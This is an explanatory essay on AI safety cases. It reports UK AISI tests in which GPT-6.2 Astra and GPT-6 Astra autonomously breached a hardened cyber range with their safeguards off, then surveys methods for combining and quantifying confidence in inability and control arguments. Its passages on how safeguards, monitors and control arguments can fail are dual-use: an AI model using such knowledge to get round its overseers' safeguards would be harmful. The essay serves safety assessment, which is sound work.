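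Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The calculation used for the 60 clean runs, applied in reverse, gives GPT-6.2 Astra a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions, with 95% confidence, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

Leaked answers are not a good explanation either. AISI had planted a way in for models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models solved the range the first time the institute used it and had no internet access. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which would be unlikely if they were recalling a solution.

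AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. This does not weaken the evidence that the models have the ability, because an inability claim is about what a model could do with its restrictions removed. AISI has said about its cyber tests in general that it disables such protections to assess a model's maximum capability. But AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) makes clear that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as they are in public use. Constantin adds that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

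The network had automated protection but no security team watching it, so the Zero Energy result does not show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once someone noticed them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which might give an alert team time to respond. Such tests have long represented defensive monitoring poorly, and *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists this weakness among the reasons for building more realistic ranges.

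The test also had a setup error. The models were supposed to start outside the protected part of the network, but a mistake in the router's configuration let them make connections that seemed to come from inside (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). This meant they could reach protected services without first compromising the outer machines. They still had no passwords, but they were in a position similar to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence about what the models can do from a foothold, but much weaker evidence about whether they could get in from outside. Repeating the test 12 times does not help with this, because every run had the same error.

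Zorz lists other limits. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and the models had one narrow goal, to recover an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password). Some of these limits made the task easier, but a smaller network offers fewer ways in. Better tools, larger budgets or human guidance might have produced stronger results, so AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

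The problems on this list do not justify dismissing the result. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical", its highest level, if the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI considers its result to support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, and the test bears most directly on the second condition. The missing security team and the setup error leave room for argument about how hardened the target was, but they do not account for the original research the models did to get in.

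AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Even with those settings fixed, 12 failures in 12 attempts would be compatible with a success rate of up to 22%. The results strongly suggest that the newer models are better at this task, but they do not show that the older GPT-5.6 Sol can't do it.

In the invented example, the firm has still not told the developer whether the safeguards were on when the model succeeded. If they were on and working as they would after release, the success is direct evidence against leg two as well as leg one.

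## Combining arguments that reach different conclusions

The developer in the invented example offers two arguments so that it doesn't have to depend entirely on either. Safety engineers call the combination a multi-legged argument and each part a leg. How much a second leg helps depends on whether both could fail for the same reason. Engineers also disagree about what to conclude when one leg fails and the other does not.

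### The analogy with redundant equipment

The system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency may have two channels, one that monitors temperature and one that monitors pressure. Either channel can trigger the shutdown, so a dangerous condition goes unnoticed only if both fail at once. In *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003) and *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004), Bloomfield and Littlewood asked whether the same reasoning works for safety arguments.

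In this version, the equivalent of a shutdown is refusing to accept the claim. The assessor rejects the claim if either leg fails, so the assessor accepts a false claim only if both legs wrongly support it. This rule also leads the assessor to reject more true claims.

Engineers used such arguments long before anyone had a theory of them. For the protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, one leg covered the quality of the design process and the other covered a direct evaluation of the finished system. Other safety cases pair a mathematical proof with testing, or have two teams analyse the same evidence without talking to each other. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, call the second leg a kind of "argument fault-tolerance", but point out that the standards recommending it gave no guidance on how much it helps.

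The main reason for a second leg is that every leg rests on assumptions, and more evidence of the same kind can't remove a doubt about them. Suppose that even if a leg's assumptions are true, its evidence leaves a 10% chance that the claim is false, and that there is also a 10% chance that the assumptions are false. If the assessor cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, the total doubt is

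0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.19,

which leaves 81% confidence. Now add another leg of the same quality. Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat two sound legs as no better than one, so the added leg helps only when the original leg's assumptions are false. If there is a 1% chance that both sets of assumptions are false, confidence rises to 89.1%. If the chance is 5%, confidence rises only to 85.5%. If it is 10%, the two sets are always false together, and confidence stays at 81%.

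Multiplying 10% by 10% to get a 1% chance treats the assumptions as independent. Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that this is realistic. If the tests turn out not to represent real use, then the engineers understood the system less well than they thought, which makes mistakes in the other leg more likely. Bloomfield and Littlewood also cite research showing that physicists were collectively overconfident about the accuracy of their measurements of physical constants, despite checking one another's measurements for more than a century.

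AI developers have another reason to want several legs. Barrett, Fox and colleagues looked at a fragment of the cyber-misuse template in which all seven parts had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part. They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might make high confidence easier to reach.

### A model of testing and verification

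Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out in detail the case of a claim that a safety system fails less than once per 1,000 times it has to act. In the testing leg of the argument, engineers run the system many times and see no failures. In the verification leg, they prove that the software matches its specification.

Their model has six variables:

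- the system's true probability of failure
- whether the specification is correct
- whether the test oracle judges results correctly
- whether testing finds any failures
- whether verification succeeds
- whether the assessor accepts the claim.

The specification connects the two legs. Engineers verify the software against it, and if its writers misunderstood what the system should do, they may well misjudge the test results in the same way.

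In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, each leg alone leaves about 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%, so the second leg removes almost two thirds of the doubt. Multiplying 12% by 12% would have given about 1.4%, which is far too optimistic.

Even the 4.5% depends on a favourable assumption. Littlewood and Wright describe the correctness of the specification and the oracle as positively linked in this example. The probabilities they print reproduce the 4.5% but make the link negative, since the chance that both are wrong is 10%, compared with 17.5% if they were independent. The same formula gives a combined doubt of about 7% with independence and about 9% with a positive link of the same size. The second leg still helps, but much less than the headline result suggests.

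Another example does have a positive link between the specification and the oracle. Each has an 80% chance of being correct, and there is a 10% chance that both are wrong. Testing alone leaves 7.4% doubt, and adding a successful verification lowers it only to 6.2%, so a developer might reasonably spend the verification money on something else.

### How good news can lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found a case in which adding a successful leg lowers confidence in the claim. The assessor starts 80% confident. A successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would raise it to 99.96%. With both results, confidence is only 96.7%, so adding the successful verification to the test results increases doubt from about 0.04% to 3.3%.

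This happens because the clean verification result is a little suspicious. The assessor initially thinks there is less than a 1% chance that the system is perfect. After the clean tests, the most likely explanation is that the system has some fault but very rarely fails. A verification against a correct specification would almost certainly have found that fault, since under the model it has only about a five-in-a-million chance of missing one. When the verification finds nothing, this explanation is no longer plausible.

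Either the system is perfect or the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that verification always succeeds when the specification is wrong. Both possibilities were unlikely beforehand, but one of them must now be true, so the probability that the specification is wrong rises from 0.04% to 3.7%. In this example a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, so the successful verification gives the assessor more reason to suspect that the clean tests, which had been the most convincing evidence, are worthless too.

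Littlewood and Wright's own explanation begins with a smaller effect. Because a broken oracle would also report no failures, the long run of clean tests slightly increases doubt about the oracle, and with it doubt about the specification.

In a different example, that effect alone lowers confidence in the claim from 99.6% to 66.8% after 17,921 tests without a failure, because the assessor now thinks it much more likely that the oracle is missing failures. AI developers could have the same problem. If the software that scores the runs in the invented example were broken, it might record 60 failures whatever the model did. The developer could check this by including some easier tasks that the model should be able to complete.

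Littlewood and Wright do not say that such reversals are common. They found the examples by computer search, and admit that some of the numbers are unlikely to match any real expert's beliefs. They could not find a case in which adding clean tests to a successful verification lowered confidence. Their examples still show that an assessor can't assume two favourable results are better than one.

The analysis covers only cases where both legs succeed. This made sense for the nuclear industry, where a failed test would rule out acceptance anyway, but it leaves out the developer's situation in the invented example. There, the security firm's report has damaged leg one, the inability argument, while leg two, the safeguards argument, seems intact.

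### What a disagreement can mean

When two legs point to different conclusions, it helps to check first whether they answer different questions, since this takes little more than careful reading. Bloomfield and Littlewood give an example in which a proof is supposed to show that software has no faults, while testing is supposed to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. A single failure during testing refutes the proof leg. But if the system handled 6,635 other demands without failing, the testing leg still supports its weaker claim with 99% confidence.

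To check for this, the developer should write out both claims in full, including the model version, the tools, the safeguards and the kind of attacker, and ask whether both could be true. In the invented example, the model may be able to complete the task with the firm's tools while the safeguards would stop anyone from using it that way. If so, the developer can accept both the firm's result and leg two, but still has to decide which claims the release depends on.

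If the claims conflict, one leg may be wrong. The developer needs a test whose result would depend on which leg is wrong. Repeating the firm's attempt with the safeguards off would test leg one, and repeating it with them on would test leg two.

A false assumption that both legs share is the hardest possibility to detect, because it usually makes them agree. If the same team tests the model's abilities and its safeguards with the same poor tools, both sets of results will look reassuring. The legs disagree only after someone exposes the assumption in one of them, and the other then looks sound because nobody has rechecked it.

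The developer can look for shared assumptions by listing the assumptions behind each leg. For any that appear on both lists, it should work out how each leg would change if the assumption were false, and then check the assumption with evidence that neither leg has used. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, warn that seemingly separate measurements often rely on the same dataset or AI model. For example, the developer might use one AI model to score both the ability tests and the safeguard tests. If that model fails to recognise a partial success, both legs could look stronger than they are.

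More than one of these explanations can apply. The firm may have answered a different question from leg two and also exposed an assumption that leg two depends on. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues would require the developer to explain the surprise before relying on the case. Their method requires the people making a release decision to show that the safety case fits with outside information or explain any discrepancies.

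### Whether one sound leg is enough

If the two legs are alternatives, it seems natural that either should be enough. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) takes this view of what it calls alternative arguments. In its example, conclusive tests and formal verification each support the claim that a system is fit for use. An assessor who has no confidence in the tests can still have some confidence in the claim because of the verification. The paper contrasts these with complementary arguments, which need every part, like the earlier example with hazards A and B.

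For two alternative legs that would each fully establish the claim if sound, their formula is

confidence = 1 − (1 − confidence in leg A) × (1 − confidence in leg B).

With 50% confidence in one leg and 75% in the other, overall confidence is 87.5%. Adding a leg can never lower the result, partly because Guiochet and colleagues assume that no piece of evidence in a safety case can be false. Under this assumption, an assessor can be unsure about evidence but can't count it against the claim. That is a serious limitation for the developer in the invented example, who has some evidence against the claim.

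Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reject the idea that "if you don't like one subcase, you can use the other." They accept a claim supported by two subcases only when assessors have found both sound. Their example is the claim that a piece of software contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover code that should never run but might after a fault. Testing covered slightly less of the software than the engineers wanted, so they added static analysis, which examines the code without running it. It would therefore be odd to treat the tests as sufficient if the static analysis failed.

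Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "concerns" for the ways the claim could be false. To calculate confidence, they count the concerns that at least one leg has ruled out, weighting each by how likely it is, rather than treating the legs as two conditions that both have to hold. Testing removes some concerns and static analysis removes others, so together they remove more than either does alone.

Suppose testing removes 95% of the concerns and static analysis removes 90%. If the two are independent, static analysis also removes 90% of the 5% that testing missed. That leaves 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. In general,

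doubt about the claim = doubt left by leg A × doubt left by leg B.

Bloomfield and Rushby call this the product of doubts. The arithmetic is the same as in Guiochet and colleagues' formula, but the two groups disagree about when an assessor may use it. For Guiochet and colleagues, a leg that inspires no confidence doesn't lower confidence in the combined argument. Bloomfield and Rushby require people to resolve every defeater before calculating anything, so they assign no number to a leg with an open defeater.

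The formula also needs a side-claim that the legs are diverse and independent. If the assessor is only 90% sure of this, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 99.5% by 90%, which gives about 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak.

Taken literally, the combined confidence of 89.5% is strange because it is lower than the 95% that testing provided alone. Bloomfield and Rushby show that even if one leg adds nothing new, confidence should be no lower than with the better leg alone. An assessor who sees a 90% chance of independence and a 10% chance of complete overlap should arrive at about 99%. Multiplying by 90% amounts to assuming that the claim has no support whenever the legs are not independent. That may be reasonable if the side-claim also includes the condition that the two legs are enough to establish the claim, as it does in their diagram of the example.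 If the side-claim concerns only independence, the result is too low.

Multiplying the doubts about each leg becomes less reliable as the legs get weaker. With 49% confidence in each of two legs, this method gives a combined confidence of 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if the legs remove the same concerns, to 98%, if they remove entirely different ones.

Both views of alternative legs are partly right. One barrier may be enough to prevent harm, just as a locked door still keeps a burglar out when the alarm is broken. But a safety case has to give people good reason to believe that the barrier holds, and a failed leg may be a sign of mistakes elsewhere in the case.

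A sensible compromise is for the developer to re-examine the surviving leg of the argument when the other fails. If the surviving leg still looks sound, the developer can rely on it alone, but should no longer draw any confidence from the failed leg.

### The two legs in numbers

This example assumes that either leg alone would prevent harm, so misuse would require both that the model can complete the dangerous task and that the safeguards fail. After the firm's unverified report, the assessor saw a 25% chance that the model could complete the task, which leaves 75% confidence in leg one. The example also assumes that the assessor has 90% confidence in the safeguards.

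If the legs fail independently, the remaining doubt is 0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5%. If the doubts overlap fully, the safeguards fail only when the model has the ability, so the doubt is 10% and leg one adds no protection beyond leg two. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, the developer couldn't put either figure in its safety case while the report remains an open defeater, but the calculation shows how much the investigation matters.

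| Situation | Doubt about inability | Doubt about safeguards | Combined doubt if independent | Combined doubt if fully overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 3.2% | 10% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| After the report | 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |
| After the report, if it also reduces trust in the safeguards | 25% | 20% | 5% | 20% |

The last row uses an invented figure of 20% to show what happens if the report affects both legs. The combined doubt is about 16 times as high as in the first row if the legs are independent, and about six times as high if they overlap fully.

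The overlap can be expressed as the probability that the safeguards fail *if the model has the ability*. Multiplying that probability by 25% gives the combined doubt. If the two doubts are independent, this conditional probability is still 10%. If they overlap fully, it is 40%, because all of the 10% chance that the safeguards fail falls within the 25% chance that the model has the ability.

This matters most if the developer confirms that the model can complete the task and learns nothing new about the safeguards. It might then drop leg one and still claim 90% confidence in leg two, which would be correct if the legs were independent. But if the doubts overlap fully, its confidence in the safeguards should now be only 60%, because it has just learned that it is in the situation where the safeguards are most likely to fail.

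Inability and control arguments probably overlap somewhat. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that both assume the system's abilities stay below some threshold. A control argument also assumes that a red team's attacks are at least as good as any the system could manage, which becomes hard to defend when the system is about as capable as human experts.

The invented example is about human attackers, but one unexpected ability could weaken both legs there too, and not only because the same weak tools may have spoiled both sets of tests. The developer may have trained its monitoring software on the kinds of attack it thought the model could carry out, so the software might not recognise the attack the firm produced. An attacker might also be able to use the model's skill to look for weaknesses in the safeguards. And once people know that the model can do the task, more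 of them have a reason to try to get past the safeguards.

The doubts needn't overlap completely, because some safeguards don't depend much on what the model can do. For example, if a developer gives access only to a few customers whose identities it has checked, an unexpected cyber ability doesn't make those checks less accurate. Such safeguards are particularly valuable as a second leg of the argument because they are less likely to fail for the same reason as the first.

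The developer can also measure the overlap more directly by testing leg two as though leg one were false. It could give its usual red team the firm's tools and the log of the successful attempt, and ask them to repeat the attempt with the safeguards on. This would test the safeguards in the situation where they are needed. If the developer had tested them this way from the start, the firm's report would have weakened leg two much less.

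## Calculating confidence without hiding contrary evidence

The invented example has only two legs, so readers can easily see how the security firm's report changes the total. A full safety case may contain hundreds of claims, and the person who decides on the release may see only one figure for the top claim. Suppose a developer has identified 20 hazards. It is 95% confident that it has dealt with each of the first 19, but only 5% confident about the last. The average is a reassuring 90.5%, but there is at least a 95% chance that a hazard remains.

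### A test of twelve methods

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence. Where they could, they reproduced the example published with each method, then changed some of the inputs and checked whether the result still made sense. Nine of the twelve methods gave implausible results. They could not test the other three, including the method of Guiochet and colleagues from the previous section, because the papers had no suitable worked example.

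In six of the methods, strong evidence for some claims could hide missing or contrary evidence about others. One of the six, which Ayoub and colleagues published in 2013, gives every claim separate scores for sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty. Graydon and Holloway extended its example to a system with 21 hazards. With good evidence about all of them, the safety claim scored 0.80 for sufficiency. They supposed next that the proof about one hazard was worthless because someone had entered the wrong premises into the software. That hazard's score dropped from 0.80 to 0.05, but the safety claim's score fell only to about 0.77.

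In another version, operating records showed that one hazard was occurring far more often than the safety case allowed. The claim about that hazard scored 0.33 for sufficiency and 0.66 for insufficiency, so the problem was clear at that level. One level up, the method averaged these scores with those of 20 good claims, which gave 0.78 for sufficiency and 0.13 for insufficiency. Ayoub and colleagues had rejected an argument whose uncertainty was high compared with its sufficiency. This argument passes that test, which does not use the insufficiency score.

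An average also depends on how finely an argument divides its claims. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a simple version of this objection, in which an argument has two claims with confidence of 95% and 50%, for an average of 72.5%. Replacing the first claim with ten smaller ones, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything about the weak claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived. They say that each part of a test campaign divided into ten would justify less confidence than the whole. That is true of evidence but not of claims, because a developer that is 95% confident it has removed a whole hazard should be at least 95% confident that it has removed any given part of it. A better answer is to weight the claims by risk. If the first claim covers half the risk, its ten parts should together get half the weight, and the average stays at 72.5%.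 The examples that Graydon and Holloway found for arguments over hazards all used equal weights.

Their main demonstration of this problem seems to contain an error. When they merged 19 of the 21 hazards into one, they reported that sufficiency fell from 0.765 to 0.079. They apparently divided by 21 instead of by the three remaining hazards, and the correct figure is about 0.56. That is still a large drop, given that merging the hazards did not change the system's safety.

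A method by Zhao and colleagues had a different fault. In their example, a system is judged safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. With 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete, the method gave 89.5% confidence in safety. Graydon and Holloway cut the 85% to 0.1%, and the result fell only to 86.4%. (Bloomfield and Rushby give the lower input as 0.01%.) The cause was a table of probabilities in which the premises had at least an 80% chance of being adequate even if the list was incomplete. Zhao and colleagues had called the table's numbers "very arbitrary".

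Some methods have the opposite problem. One by Cyra and Górski multiplies the assessor's beliefs about the hazards, so small doubts build up quickly. In a test with 20 hazards, the assessor was sure that the developer had dealt with four, had very high confidence about 13 and high confidence about three. The resulting confidence in safety was very low. A system with almost no evidence about one of its hazards got the same rating, so the result did not distinguish ordinary imperfections from a serious gap.

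These tests use extreme inputs, and Graydon and Holloway accept that a method could fail them and still be accurate most of the time. But evidence that strongly contradicts the rest of a safety case is an extreme input, and an assessor most needs the method to work when there is such evidence.

There was also little evidence that the methods work in ordinary cases. Most inventors offered a single example with a plausible result. One team ran an experiment with 31 students and used the same data to set up and test its method. Graydon and Holloway want researchers to check whether different people get similar results with a method, and whether systems that score higher have fewer accidents. The first check alone would not be enough, since a method that always reported "medium" confidence would pass it.

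### Separating disbelief from ignorance

Ayoub and colleagues based their method on Dempster-Shafer theory, which addresses a weakness of ordinary probabilities. A probability of 50% could mean strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all. In Dempster-Shafer theory, an assessor divides a total of 1 among the possible answers, and can also assign some of it to a group of answers without choosing between them.

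Bloomfield and Rushby explain belief and plausibility with a noisy sensor that has to identify the colour of a signal light. Suppose the assessor puts 0.6 on red, 0.3 on "red or yellow" and 0.1 on "any colour". The belief in red is 0.6, the part that supports red specifically. Its plausibility is 1 minus the belief that the light is not red. Nothing counts against red, so its plausibility is 1. Yellow has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.4.

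In leg one of the invented example, the model either can complete the task or cannot. The assessor earlier gave likelihood ratios of 0.3 for the 60 clean runs and 10 for the firm's unverified message. In this theory, the assessor could use the runs to assign 0.7 to "cannot" and leave 0.3 unknown, and use the message to assign 0.9 to "can" and leave 0.1 unknown.

Dempster's rule combines two independent sources by multiplying each amount from one by each amount from the other.

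| | Message: can (0.9) | Message: unknown (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs: cannot (0.7)** | Conflict, 0.63 | Cannot, 0.07 |
| **Runs: unknown (0.3)** | Can, 0.27 | Unknown, 0.03 |

The assessor then discards the conflict and divides the remaining amounts by their total, 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. The result is 0.73 for "can", 0.19 for "cannot" and 0.08 unknown. The 0.73 is much higher than the earlier result of 25%, because that calculation started from a 10% chance that the model had the ability. If the assessor adds the 10% as a third source, Dempster's rule also gives 25%.

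The final figures do not show that the two sources contradicted each other, because the assessor discarded the conflict, which made up 63% of the total. Discarding conflict can lead to absurd conclusions, as in an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Two doctors examine a patient. The first assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the second assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, and their combined support for it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 and scales the 0.0001 up to 1. The result is that the patient certainly has a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

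The rule's result is defensible if both doctors are completely reliable, because each gave the other's main diagnosis a zero, which leaves a tumour as the only possibility. But once two experts have contradicted each other this strongly, it is unreasonable to treat both as completely reliable. Shafer's own remedy is discounting, in which the assessor moves part of each source's belief to "unknown" before combining the sources. Moving only 1% reduces the belief in a tumour from 100% to 1.5%. Other researchers changed the rule itself.

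| Method | Treatment of the conflict | Result for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | Discards it | Tumour 100% |
| Discounting by 1%, then Dempster's rule | Discards it after allowing that each doctor may be unreliable | Meningitis 49%, concussion 49%, tumour 1.5%, unknown 0.5% |
| Yager's rule | Adds it to "unknown" | Unknown 99.99%, tumour 0.01% |
| Dubois and Prade's rule | Assigns it to "one of these two is right" | "Meningitis or concussion" 98%, nearly all the rest on pairs that include a tumour |
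| Averaging | Blends the two opinions without measuring it | Meningitis 49.5%, concussion 49.5%, tumour 1% |

For leg one, Yager's rule gives 0.27 for "can", 0.07 for "cannot" and 0.66 unknown. Dubois and Prade's rule gives the same result, because "can or cannot" covers every possibility. For someone deciding on the release, these figures would be less misleading than Dempster's 0.73. But the 0.66 doesn't show whether evidence is missing or contradictory, so the developer should also report the conflict of 0.63.

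Averaging two opinions about the same question is fairly harmless, but averaging across different hazards, as Ayoub and colleagues' method does, is much worse. Their method kept disbelief separate from ignorance throughout, but the contrary evidence still almost disappeared at the next level up.

### Adding doubts and multiplying confidence

When a conclusion needs every one of several claims to be true, there are two simpler ways to calculate confidence. In the sum-of-doubts method, the assessor adds up the doubts:

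doubt about the conclusion ≤ doubt about claim 1 + … + doubt about claim n.

This is a worst case, which holds however the claims are related. In the product method, the assessor treats the claims as independent and multiplies:

confidence in the conclusion = confidence in claim 1 × … × confidence in claim n.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried both methods on the fragment described earlier, which covers the developer's promise to detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline. Its seven parts are three claims with evidence and four side-claims. With their illustrative estimates, the product method gave about 20% confidence. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the sum-of-doubts method gave zero confidence.

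The earlier figure of about 99.3% per part comes from these formulas. If the seven parts share the 5% of doubt equally, each can have about 0.71%, which means 99.29% confidence. With the product method, each part needs confidence equal to the seventh root of 0.95, or about 99.27%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues think such confidence would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of the claims, given how poorly people understand frontier AI. A complete safety case is also much larger, and with 100 parts the sum-of-doubts method would require 99.95% confidence in each.

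Under either formula, overall confidence cannot exceed confidence in the weakest claim. If confidence in one of the seven parts fell to 5%, overall confidence could be at most 5%. However, adding any claim that is less than certain lowers the result, so a thorough safety case tends to score worse than a sketchy one. A developer could improve its score by omitting a side-claim that it ought to defend.

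In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the sum-of-doubts and product formulas for general use. They had found that the formulas always gave very low confidence in the top claim and largely failed to reflect the structure of the argument. Their new method uses different formulas for different relationships between claims. For three claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, the sum of doubts gives 55% and the product gives 61%. If each claim instead covers an equal and separate part of the problem, the answer is the average, 85%. If the claims independently support the same conclusion, multiplying the doubts leaves 0.3% doubt, or 99.7% confidence. The assessor therefore has to understand how the claims are related before choosing a formula.

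The new method doesn't make the cyber example any easier. Bloomfield and Rushby concluded that multiplication is exactly right there, because the developer has to detect the attack, then revise the safety case, then take the system offline. Multiplying confidence of 48%, 81% and 56% for these steps, they got about 22%. Arguments like this one therefore still need roughly 99.3% confidence in each part, provided that each figure is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

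### What practitioners think of the numbers

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The participants preferred qualitative methods. Barrett, Fox and colleagues counted 13 who had a negative view of numerical methods, one who had a positive view and five who had no clear opinion. Some doubted that anyone could reliably turn qualitative information into a single number. The one person with a positive view had used Bayesian networks, which model how claims depend on each other, and had found that experts could give useful estimates.

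The group is small, and no more than two members named Bayesian networks, Dempster-Shafer theory or Assurance 2.0 as a way to gain confidence. Many may have been judging methods they had never used.

A survey that Graydon and Holloway discuss gave a more favourable result. Of 21 safety experts, 13 agreed that one method would make assessments more accurate, and none disagreed. But the experts had just watched a presentation about the method, and people in such surveys sometimes give the answers they think the researchers want. Graydon and Holloway also found that the method could give very high confidence in a list of hazards drawn up by one incompetent engineer and checked by another. One of the method's questions was whether there was information on the staff's competence, and the answer would be yes even if that information showed a long record of incompetence.

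Neither group's opinions show whether the numbers are accurate. Words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently before the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. A developer that replaces "75%" with "fairly confident" may only make a disagreement harder to notice.

### Resolving defeaters before calculating

To keep contrary evidence from being buried, Bloomfield and Rushby require people to deal with every defeater before they calculate anything, as mentioned in the previous section. Between these two steps, people check that the argument is sound, which requires every claim in it to be true. If a case fails either of the first two steps, a high confidence figure doesn't make up for it.

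This works well on the examples where the older methods failed. If a developer is only 5% confident that it has removed a hazard, no reasonable assessor would mark that claim as true, so they would never average it with the other 19. Nor would they accept a list of hazards as complete when it is almost certainly incomplete. The new arithmetic would also reveal the incomplete list, because the assessor multiplies confidence in the other claims by confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete. If those are 90% and 0.1%, the result is 0.09%.

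However, Bloomfield and Rushby admit that when there are many hazards, the new formulas are no more sensitive to one weak claim than the old averages. Protection against overlooking a weak claim therefore depends entirely on the earlier steps and the people who carry them out. Bloomfield and Rushby also give no general cut-off for how weak a claim must be before assessors should stop, and their own calculation for the cyber example includes a claim with 48% confidence. They were reworking someone else's illustration, but a strict assessor would have stopped at that claim before calculating overall confidence.

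Residual doubts could still disappear from the final figure. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors either include a number for each doubt or leave the doubts out, because people have already judged the risk to be negligible. Including them is safer, since a reader can then see how much the result depends on that judgement.

For a case that has passed the earlier steps, the number helps in comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence would be most useful. It can also correct an overly optimistic estimate of risk. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

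overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong),

where P is confidence in the argument. Suppose a developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, and is 95% confident in the argument. If the chance would be one in 100 should the argument be wrong, the overall risk is about one in 2,000. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt.

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, try a different way to keep contrary evidence from being hidden. They calculate only the lowest belief that an argument justifies. They do not count the chance that the conclusion is true despite a false premise, which is where the 86% in the hazard-list example came from. They report sensible results on the cases where the earlier methods failed. These results are encouraging, but they do not show that different assessors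 would agree or that the figures would predict accidents.

In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) rate each claim as true, false or uncertain, without using numbers. An assessor normally calls a claim true only if it has consistent evidence from a trusted source, obtained by a sound method, and someone has actively looked for evidence against it. In their example, a machine-learning tool finds cracks in test images about as well as human experts do. But experts might find more cracks when they inspect a structure in person, so the claim that the tool matches them stays uncertain. Hafver and colleagues warn against converting the ratings into probabilities, because that would suggest more precision than the knowledge supports. They have not yet tested the method on real cases.

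The main drawback of Bloomfield and Rushby's order is that the developer has no confidence figure while a defeater is open. According to Barrett, Fox and colleagues, any earlier figure for a claim above an unresolved defeater becomes meaningless, though figures elsewhere in the argument may still stand. In the invented example, the developer therefore loses its figures for leg one and the top claim when the firm's message arrives, which is also when its executives are most likely to ask how worried they should be. If the safety team refuses to answer, somebody else will probably offer an unchecked guess.

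The team could instead give two provisional answers, outside the safety case, using the figures from the previous section. If the firm made a mistake, the chance that the model has the ability and the safeguards fail is between 0.3% and 3.2%, depending on how much the doubts about the two legs overlap. If the firm is right, the chance is between 10% and 40%. The combined figure of 2.5% after the report, calculated by assuming the legs are independent, would hide this difference. Executives can see from both ranges that the answer depends mostly on whether the report is true.

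## Deciding whether to deploy while doubts remain open

In the invented example, the executives know that the risk depends mostly on whether the security firm's report is true. Finding out may take weeks, and they have to decide what to do with the model in the meantime.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, recommend considering how critical the decision is, as well as how critical the system is. This means asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether anyone could then recover from it. For cars and aircraft, published standards specify how much assurance work each level of risk requires. Barrett, Fox and colleagues noted in 2025 that frontier AI developers had no such standard and had to work this out for themselves.

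### Five decision rules

Under the strictest rule, any open defeater blocks the release. This rule follows naturally from Assurance 2.0, in which one open defeater leaves the top claim unsupported. It is easy to check, and nobody can get around it with a favourable average. In the invented example, the developer would have to wait until it had settled all three doubts from the firm's report, even if it calculated that the risk was tiny.

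The drawback is that the rule treats an unclear definition the same as a working attack. Few safety cases for frontier models would pass, so a developer under pressure would be tempted to mark doubts as resolved without resolving them. The rule also does not account for the downsides of waiting.

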